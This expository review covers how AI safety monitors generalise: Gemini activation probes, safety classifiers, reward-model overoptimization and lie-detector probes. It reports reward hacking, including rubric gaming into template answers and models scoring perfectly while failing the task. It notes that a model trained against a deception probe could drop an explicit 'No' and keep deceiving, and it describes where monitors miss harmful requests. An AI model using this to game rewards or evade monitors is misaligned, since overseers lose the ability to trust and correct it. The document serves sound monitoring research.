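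Kramár and colleagues tested probes on the kinds of change Google expected in real use. The training set for their cyberattack probes had 3,175 prompts, and only 41 were conversations with several turns. The test prompts included harmless coding requests from a different Google product and harmless questions about cybersecurity. The researchers made very long prompts by combining short requests with code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

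The table gives error rates in percent. "Missed" is the share of harmful requests a tool failed to flag, and "false" is the share of harmless ones it flagged. The harmless multi-turn conversations discuss cybersecurity, which makes them hard to tell from harmful ones.

| Tool | Short: missed | Long: missed | Long: false | Multi-turn: missed | Multi-turn: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
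| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Maximum | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Attention in windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

The results on long prompts match the invented example. The plain average and the attention probe missed nearly all the harmful requests, while the maximum found them but raised many more false alarms. One version of the maximum with twenty sets of weights flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. A probe that took the highest average within a window kept both error rates low, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

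Varied training data solved the same problem without a new design. An ordinary attention probe missed 87.9% of the harmful requests in long prompts, while one also trained on long prompts missed 1.3%. But training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, because their activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. The windowed design got a similar result at lower cost.

Neither remedy helped as much on multi-turn conversations, where all the probes in the table missed more than a quarter of the harmful cases. Training included few such conversations, which may be part of the reason. The false-alarm rates on them are imprecise. They are consistent with a test set of 61 harmless conversations, in which one conversation would change a rate by 1.6 percentage points.

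These results may be unfair to the simplest probe, the linear one. Kramár and colleagues also tested the same designs on public datasets where the training and test data came from the same distribution. The linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while the attention probe reached 0.975 and logistic regression in earlier work had reached 0.944. They attribute the linear probe's low score to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Better settings might have reduced its errors on short prompts, but they wouldn't have prevented the dilution in long ones.

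Kramár and colleagues automated their search over probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a probe's code, building on the versions that score best on validation data. The researchers estimate that, after trying about 2,500 designs, the system had closed roughly half the gap in test error between the original attention probe and the best possible probe. The improvement was smaller on test data than on validation data, partly because the search had favored designs with lucky random starting points.

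The probes also worked well when paired with a prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies prompts that it scores very high or very low, and Flash classifies the rest. With about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, the pair had a lower overall error than either tool alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The margins of error were wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

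Google has since put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses, which shows that such probes are practical to run at scale. But the error rates above come from fixed test sets, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones.

### Trained classifiers and general models

A company can also monitor text with a separate language model, either one trained specifically to recognize dangerous content or a general model prompted to judge the text. The trained model is more heavily fitted, so by the usual claim it should do worse than the prompted one on unfamiliar data.

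Early results from BELLS, a benchmark for such monitors, supported this prediction. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that general models with a very simple prompt consistently outperformed five specialized commercial products. Results were less one-sided in the benchmark's larger successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested 33 monitors from 17 developers. The best trained classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, caught 94.9% of ordinary harmful requests and flagged no harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3% of harmless ones. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, and the typical trained classifier was about five times as fast.

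This part of the benchmark is relatively easy, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases. In most categories, up to 40% of the examples came from existing safety datasets, which some developers may have used for training. The test also seems to have favored a small Mistral model, because another Mistral model had written some of the prompts. The small model's score fell from 97% to 94% after the researchers had those prompts paraphrased, while the other monitors' scores hardly changed.

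The trained classifiers varied much more in their false-alarm rates. On harmless requests whose unusual form resembles an attack, the median rate was 50.4% for specialized detectors and 14.2% for general models. Waibl and colleagues suggest that many trained classifiers rely on surface features of the attacks they were trained on. Part of the gap may also arise because some of these products are designed to detect suspicious form, while the benchmark counts only harmful intent.

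Two specialized detectors caught 92.1% and 95.6% of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model processes, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the general models' prompt asked about harm and didn't mention injection, so the gap may be due more to the prompt than to the models. A general model depends on its instructions much as a trained classifier depends on its examples.

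Good in-distribution scores can hide a trained classifier's weaknesses. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) examines safety classifiers with 400 million parameters. They lost between 8 and 23 percentage points of accuracy on prompts written in capital letters. They also often flagged harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, a problem that their accuracy on data like the training set did not reveal.

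It is hard to tell how much of the difference between two trained safety classifiers comes from fitting. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes how developers built three of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on the company's own labels. Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard consists of Llama-3.1-8B plus a small set of weights trained on a partly synthetic, multilingual dataset. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a cut-down version of a larger model, further trained on text and images. If one of them performed better on a new dataset, the cause could be its starting model, its data or its training method.

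Comparisons that hold some of these constant are more informative. The clearest comparison for training data is Gemini's attention probe, which kept the same design but went from missing most of the harmful long prompts to missing almost none after its training data changed. For model size, Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of general models from the same families on disguised harmful requests. In five pairs, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms, but it rarely caught more of the harmful requests. Ministral 14B had a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, compared with 29.3% for the 3B version, but it also detected fewer harmful requests (68.3% against 74.4%). Larger models didn't clearly help probes either. In Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's tests on new essay collections, probes at the best layers scored an average of 0.452 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.453 with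 the 8-billion-parameter one.

Comparing the same model with and without training isolates the effect of fitting. McKenzie and colleagues made this comparison on their six unseen datasets, after training models on the same synthetic conversations as the probes. With only a prompt, Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the probes, but after training it had one of the best average AUROCs. Training on synthetic data therefore improved this model's judgments on real conversations. Gemma-3-12B, although larger, did worse than the probes both with a prompt and after training. The researchers think they may not have tuned its training enough. Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed, so a single trained classifier is weak evidence about the general effect of training.

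## Reward models: what happens when a system is trained against the tool

Training a model on a reward model's scores shifts the answers the reward model must judge away from the data it was fitted to. A reward model's brittleness therefore depends on both how closely developers fitted it and how hard the later training searches for high scores. That search can make even a tool that nobody fitted to the task unreliable.

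### From preference pairs to a score

Developers start with pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better answer. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two of these numbers into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

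Rewards of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of winning. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so only differences between rewards matter. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual training loss for each pair:

log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

This is logistic regression on differences. Suppose developers freeze the language model and fit only a final linear layer, so that r = w·h, where h is the activation at the end of the answer. The first training step then gives the difference in means, as it does for a probe. Here that is the average chosen activation minus the average rejected one, and it is the crudest reward model of this kind. Developers often update all the language model's weights instead, which makes the reward model far more flexible than a linear probe.

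The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. It usually maximizes

average reward − λ × KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n, the standard formula is KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 60,000.

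*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of what the λ term controls. A model gives two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a third answer 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model ranks the two ordinary answers correctly, so it looks informative, but it gives the rare answer the highest reward because of a spurious feature. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales. If the rare answer's reward is 0.1 above the best answer's, then after training at λ = 0.05 it is still less than a third as common as the best answer. With the same reward model at λ = 0.02, it is six times as common.

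### How selection makes rare errors common

Suppose an answer's quality and the error in its score are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest score among 100 answers averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average each accounts for half of that score. The chosen answer's expected quality is therefore 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the developer could select on quality directly.

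The score overstates the quality by a factor of two, but selecting from more answers still improves quality. With 10,000 answers, the expected score is 5.45 and the expected quality is 2.72. Quality would fall only if the errors had a different distribution or changed as the answers changed.

Two scorers rate answers whose quality is again standard normal. The sharp scorer is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000 and overrates the other one by 10 points. The rough scorer is always off by 1 point, up or down with equal probability. On random pairs of answers, the sharp scorer picks the better one 99.9% of the time and the rough scorer 79% of the time.

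| Answers to choose from | Sharp scorer: score | Sharp scorer: quality | Rough scorer: score | Rough scorer: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 2.13 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 2.27 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.69 | 1.37 | 4.04 | 3.04 |

With 10 answers, the sharp scorer is clearly better. With 100, the two perform almost equally well. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer has the 10-point error, and such an answer nearly always gets the top score, whatever its quality. The rough scorer's errors can't exceed 1 point, so they matter less as the best answers improve. The rough scorer is therefore better with 1,000 answers, although neither scorer has changed and the answers all come from the same source.

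The sharp scorer's errors never exceed 10 points, so with enough candidates it would start to select for quality again, among the overrated answers. Heavy-tailed errors, which have no upper limit, prevent this recovery. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that with such errors a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no gain in true quality, even under a KL penalty. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best model under the penalty does improve, and weakening the penalty can raise its quality without limit.

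An inaccurate score does not always lead to a decline. If a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, best-of-n still picks the right one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis with four possible outcomes as search increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on whether the errors favor the answers the search can find. The same paper describes a case in which someone revised a prompt, without training any weights, to raise a score for how closely a model's explanations matched reference explanations. One revision copied the references' wording, which raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not make the model more precise at finding defects.

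### The gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this process at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

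The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d = √KL, two formulas fit the gold reward:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how much quality the early optimization gains, and β how quickly the gains give way to losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). Halving β while α stays the same would double both the distance a developer can go before the gold reward starts to fall and the gold reward at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

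Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers leaving the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training pairs, the reward model learns to reward length, a spurious feature in probe terms, and the optimized model then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors quality always rises with the score.

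The largest proxies did best, though they should have done worst if close fitting were the problem. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly under both methods, and the peak gold reward rose. More preference data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold reward, but using four times as much data improved it substantially. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs were equally robust, whether that loss came from size or data. In this experiment, proxies that did better on familiar data also lasted longer under optimization.

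A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy faster: the model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The KL penalty mostly acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also note that the models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves might not hold for more capable ones. The gold reward also doesn't include the errors of human judges, which would be a further source of mismatch.

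Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which makes the cruder tool more brittle in this case. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

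Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to measure how the highest achievable gold reward depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. The gain at this peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Growth in proportion to log M fit the smallest proxy about equally well, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows a particular formula.

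Their theory treats the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer who has seen M comparisons knows something about at most 2M answers and nothing about the rest. The expected gain therefore can't exceed that of picking the best of the known answers that suit the prompt:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL budget and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise this limit and may do harm if the proxy is imperfect. More data raises the limit slowly. If we ignore p, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the achievable gain grows by only about 41%.

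### When the judge is a fixed checklist

The proxies discussed so far were trained on preference data, so their fit and the search both contributed to the decline. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a reward that was not fitted to such data. For each medical question, a written rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and a general language model, GPT-4o mini, checks each item. The reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to provide the gold score. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so using it for every training answer was not practical.

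The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. The gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. When they trained the model on science questions instead, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

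A cheap judge that is always too generous by the same amount would produce a constant gap, not one curve falling as the other rises. The gold judge could still have errors that change as the answers change. But the answers support the first interpretation. Late in training they were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in the science run every one reached the length limit. Such templates satisfy generic items like "well-organized" on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* also reports a loss of variety in the answers, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same narrowing in image generators trained to maximize a reward.

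The paper is named after its remedy, which is to remove a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a prompt are scored with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The tests use the full rubric. The table gives gold scores in percent for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Items removed at each step | Medical: best | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: steps 400–600 |
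|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best medical score. It mainly slowed the decline without preventing it. With half the items removed, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. A developer who had stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have lost little, but finding that peak requires the expensive judge. Removing 60% of the items made the medical results slightly worse than removing none. The researchers ran each condition once, so small differences between dropout rates mean little.

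Yang and colleagues suggest that randomly removing items makes the training signal noisier for answers that owe their lead to a single item. Suppose one answer beats the others by satisfying one item with weight 4, and another does so by satisfying four items with weight 1 each. Removing each item with probability 0.5 halves the expected lead of both answers, from 4 to 2, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

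Two other results fit the idea. If a rubric repeats a requirement in three items, removing each item independently with 50% probability eliminates all three only an eighth of the time, and any remaining copies still reward the same shortcut. Removing similar items together improved the gold score in both subjects and at every model size. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the items that best separate the current answers, ended with a gold score of 27.0% on the medical test, below the 28.2% with no intervention. Its best score, 31.0%, was close to that of the other runs, so concentrating the reward hurt performance late in training, when the model had been optimized most against the rubric.

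Long training against a proxy doesn't always reduce quality. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) trained models against several proxies, including a group with matched accuracy on held-out pairs. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward came without a corresponding gain in gold reward, but gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing. In such a case, the proxy score overstates the improvement, but the model keeps the quality it gained.

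### Does a more accurate reward model train a better one?

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs a model ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy can be a poor guide to how well training will go. If one reward model scores a bad answer 0.50 and a good one 0.51, while another scores them 0 and 1, both rank the pair correctly, but the first provides almost no training signal. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward across the answers the model being trained currently gives. If V is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times longer.

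They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with another reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs. Some pairs contained Pythia's own answers, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models.

| Training pairs with Pythia's own answers | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
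|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.656 | 0.732 | 0.616 |
| 50% | 0.640 | 0.758 | 0.555 |
| 25% | 0.616 | 0.754 | 0.438 |
| 0% | 0.587 | 0.762 | 0.314 |

The first and last rows show a rank reversal. The proxy trained only on UltraFeedback is the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the answers it will have to score. All the proxies were fitted the same way, so the difference comes from their training data. As with the medical probes trained on a mixture of writing styles, training on a mixture loses little accuracy. The second proxy almost matches the first on Pythia's answers and is 0.10 better on the others. Training against proxies with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on Pythia's answers tended to reduce gold reward.

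Razin and colleagues also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between the gold rewards without changing their order. Training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies worked better than training on the gold reward. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial reward model, which was designed to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

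Accuracy matters more the longer the training runs. In the same experiments, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models reached a given gold reward while moving the model less from its starting point. An inaccurate reward model with high variance moves a model quickly, possibly in the wrong direction. One public reward model had the highest variance for every language model the researchers tried and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the gold reward.

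RewardBench 2 is a broader test in which a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four (except in one category, where several are correct). It has 1,865 prompts, most of them new and from real users. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on it, then used each to choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between the two results was 0.87. We should expect this, since best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. The two-scorer example suggests that the correlation might weaken with thousands of candidates.

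Reinforcement learning gave different results. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B, an open model that starts with an average test score of 54.1, against 17 of the reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models, with average test scores near the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preferences. But performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model from Tulu's or trained on different prompts. In those cases, some of the top scorers on the benchmark gave little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a good reward model rather than simply downloading the model.

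Extra training did no clear harm here either. Developers have often trained reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, but eight of the 18 best models that Malik and colleagues trained had gone through two passes, and several of these also did well in reinforcement learning. Selecting models by their benchmark scores may be a greater risk. Leading models score about 20 points higher on the original RewardBench than on the new version. Scores on the two benchmarks also correlate less strongly for other developers' models than for the researchers' own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

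However, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites a comparison of several measures in which accuracy on human preferences best predicted the outcome of training. The conflicting results can be reconciled if accuracy is informative among reward models with similar variance and suitable training data, but misleading when the models differ in these respects.

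### Scorers that reason before they score

An ordinary reward model reads an answer and outputs a number in one step. A generative scorer is more elaborate because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If elaborate tools were generally brittle, the generative scorer should lose more accuracy than the ordinary model on unfamiliar data.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs as critics. A critic predicts how likely a model is to finish a partly written solution correctly, and these predictions help determine which steps deserve credit during training. Both critics learned from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. The table gives their mean squared errors.

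| Test problems | One-step critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, as in training | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500, easier problems | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024, harder problems | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, science questions | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic is more accurate than the one-step critic on every dataset, and its lead is larger on new data. Both critics have lower errors on the last two sets than on the training source, so these sets may be easier to predict and don't show how much accuracy either critic lost on new data. On MATH-500, the one-step critic's error was roughly double its error on the training source, while the generative critic's was half again as large. In reinforcement learning, the model trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared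 with 50.4% for the one-step critic, but each step took about 2.1 times as much computation.

A critic is under less optimization pressure than a reward model because it serves as a baseline for judging steps, the final reward still comes from checking the answer, and the critic keeps learning as the model changes. Shan and colleagues regard critics as more resistant to exploitation for this reason. Their results are good evidence that a more expressive scorer can generalize better, but weaker evidence that it would stay reliable if a model were optimized against it.

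Generative reward models do break when a system is trained against them. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports training runs in which models earned perfect scores from a generative reward model while their test accuracy fell almost to zero, because they had found ways to make the reward model grade something other than the task. Ranking answers better also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be better for training. *RRC* (2026) compares a generative and a one-step reward model trained on the same preferences with the same 3-billion-parameter base model. The generative one ranked answers much better but brought only marginal gains when its scores served as rewards.

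Richer training signals can also help without changing the design. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained one-step reward models on judgments by a stronger "teacher" language model. The standard version used only the teacher's choice between two answers. In the fuller version, the teacher also rewrote rejected answers with as few changes as possible, so that the pair differed only in what made one better, and scored each answer so that the reward model could learn how much better it was. This version also trained the reward model to keep its ability to generate text.

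On EvalBiasBench, which tests for reliance on superficial cues, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 57.5% with GPT-4o as the teacher and from 47.5% to 63.8% with Qwen3-14B. Models trained against the fuller version also followed instructions better. The reliance on superficial cues is clearer on RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the standard version scored 91.9% on easy pairs and 13.6% on hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. The fuller version scored 86.4% and 32.2%.

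The ranking reverses again here, and the simpler recipe is the brittle one. It had learned style as a spurious feature, and the near-identical pairs weakened the link between style and the label. Much of the difference is due to the training data. When Zhou and colleagues started from an existing set of carefully labelled pairs, the standard version scored 43.2% on the hard pairs and the fuller version 42.0%.

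### Which lessons apply to probes

Reward models depend on their training data much as probes do. They can rely on a spurious feature such as style, and they improve when the training data include the kind of case they will be used on. A reward model that is more accurate than another on one data source may be less accurate on a different source.

The preference for crude tools doesn't carry over to reward models. Larger reward models lasted longer under optimization, repeated passes over the data did no clear harm, and smaller models relied more on length. None of these comparisons includes a difference-in-means reward model, so they don't show how one would perform. But it would have no built-in protection, since training can shift any feature that separates the class averages. For example, the role-play lie detector put weight on an explicit "No", so a model trained to lower its score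 could avoid the word and go on deceiving.

A probe comes under this pressure when developers add its score to the training reward, but not when they use it only to raise alarms. Less obviously, the pressure also arises when developers try 1,000 prompts or model versions and keep the one with the lowest deception score. This is best-of-n selection, and its result depends on the probe's rarest and largest errors. Those errors barely affect AUROC. In the two-scorer example, the scorer that was right on 99.9% of pairs made the worse choice from 1,000 candidates.

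## Building a monitor for data it has not seen

To build a monitor, a developer first decides what it should detect and collects examples of it. These decisions can affect accuracy on new data more than the later choice between a difference in means and a fitted probe. The developer then sets an alarm threshold, which can fail even when the probe ranks cases well.

### Define the behavior and the expected changes

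A developer who wants to detect deception should first decide which cases count. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts it as a lie when a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, because the model contradicts what it says as an ordinary assistant. A developer worried about models that secretly work against their operators may not want an alarm here. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent by training probes to detect only statements that the model believes are false. The drawback is that the probes don't target statements that are true but misleading. In most of the training data, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so anyone can check the label.

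The developer should also list the changes to expect after release, such as new languages, longer conversations or the use of software tools, and collect test data for each. The Gemini results strongly support this step, because a developer who tested only short prompts would not have found that the attention probe missed most harmful requests in long ones.

### Choose examples that rule out shortcuts

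A probe's performance on new data can depend heavily on the instructions used to produce its training examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the same factual statements under an honest and a dishonest system prompt (the standing instructions to a model). They trained 2,000 logistic regression probes to tell the two apart, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC on other deception datasets, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

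These figures don't compare training data with fitting methods, because every probe used logistic regression. They also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and the prompts may have differed more than the facts did. Still, on one set of lies told under pressure, changing the pair of prompts raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Few of the gaps between difference in means and logistic regression in the transfer tests were that large.

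*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* shows how training examples can mislead a probe. Three language models answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician. On Llama-3.3-70B, most of the eight earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But a probe could do this just by detecting which system prompt the model had received. When the researchers put both answers after the character's prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438.

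The researchers suspected that many of the probes detected obedience instead of truth. To check, they wrote arithmetic questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong answers as more truthful.

Changing the training data fixed most of these failures. The researchers started with a logistic regression probe trained on true and false statements. They then added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so answering truthfully meant disobeying. The table shows AUROCs before and after the change. The new training data also included statements on one extra topic, which made almost no difference on Llama.

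| Model | Separate system prompts | Same system prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.899 → 0.980 | 0.885 → 0.976 | 0.105 → 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.735 → 0.945 | 0.668 → 0.900 | 0.035 → 0.988 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.672 → 0.964 | 0.215 → 0.988 | 0.044 → 1.000 |

This is good evidence for the value of training data, because the fitting method stayed the same. The near-perfect formatting scores are less impressive, since the researchers designed the new examples to remove that shortcut. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe passed the formatting test and two similar tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

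Crude probes could fail too. The two lowest scores on Llama with separate system prompts, 0.549 and 0.196, came from probes made by subtracting the activation for one word from that for another. One of these probes used "yes" and "no" as answers to "Are you a helpful AI?", which amounts to a difference in means with one example per class.

How many kinds of training example a monitor needs depends on what it detects. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on others. The table gives typical AUROCs on Gemma-3-27B.

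| Property to detect | Conversations written by language models | Conversations from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply that follows the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A probe trained to detect high-stakes situations in one kind of conversation works almost as well on the other kinds. Instruction-following probes need examples of each kind, but about 11 generated examples were typically enough for half of the possible improvement on that kind. A developer can run the same test before release by listing the kinds of conversation to expect and generating a few dozen examples of each. The result will probably be too optimistic, because probes for all three properties transferred better between generated conversations than between existing ones.

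### One broad probe or several matched ones

Natarajan and colleagues recommend building a separate probe for each type of deception that matters to the developer. They used prompts for 16 types, including bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets. A probe with standard prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on small samples from three of the datasets, averaged 0.721. Using the best of the 16 for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the test results.

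Part of this gain seems to be real. When the researchers chose a probe using half of a dataset, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated conversations with known types of deception. The probe matched to each type beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types but was among the top three for only eight. Even a developer who knows the type of deception should therefore test several probes.

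A developer who doesn't know the type of lie can use a single probe and lose most of the gain, or run all 16. If each probe wrongly flags 1% of honest answers and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag about 15%. Keeping the total at 1% would require each probe to flag only about 0.06%, so they would miss more lies. The actual increase in false flags or missed lies should be smaller because many of the probes gave similar scores.

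Broad training data may make this choice less necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, ranging from ordinary chats to deception games. They tested whether the probes could detect AI agents pursuing a hidden task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agents' actions. The probes improved with more transcripts from each family. The researchers also used more flexible probes than Natarajan and colleagues, so the difference between the two studies isn't due to data alone.

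*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites a finding that a probe trained on several settings performs about as well as the best probe trained on one. Developers rarely know in advance which setting will produce the best probe, so a broad probe is a reasonable default, with a matched probe added for any specific threat.

### Hold out whole sources and compare tools

Once the data are ready, the developer should test each candidate on sources left out of its training. A source should include everything made in the same way, such as all dialogues based on one template. Otherwise, near-copies of the test examples remain in the training set. Tests on familiar data overestimate how well a monitor will work on new data, as *Latent Undertow* and many other transfer tests show.

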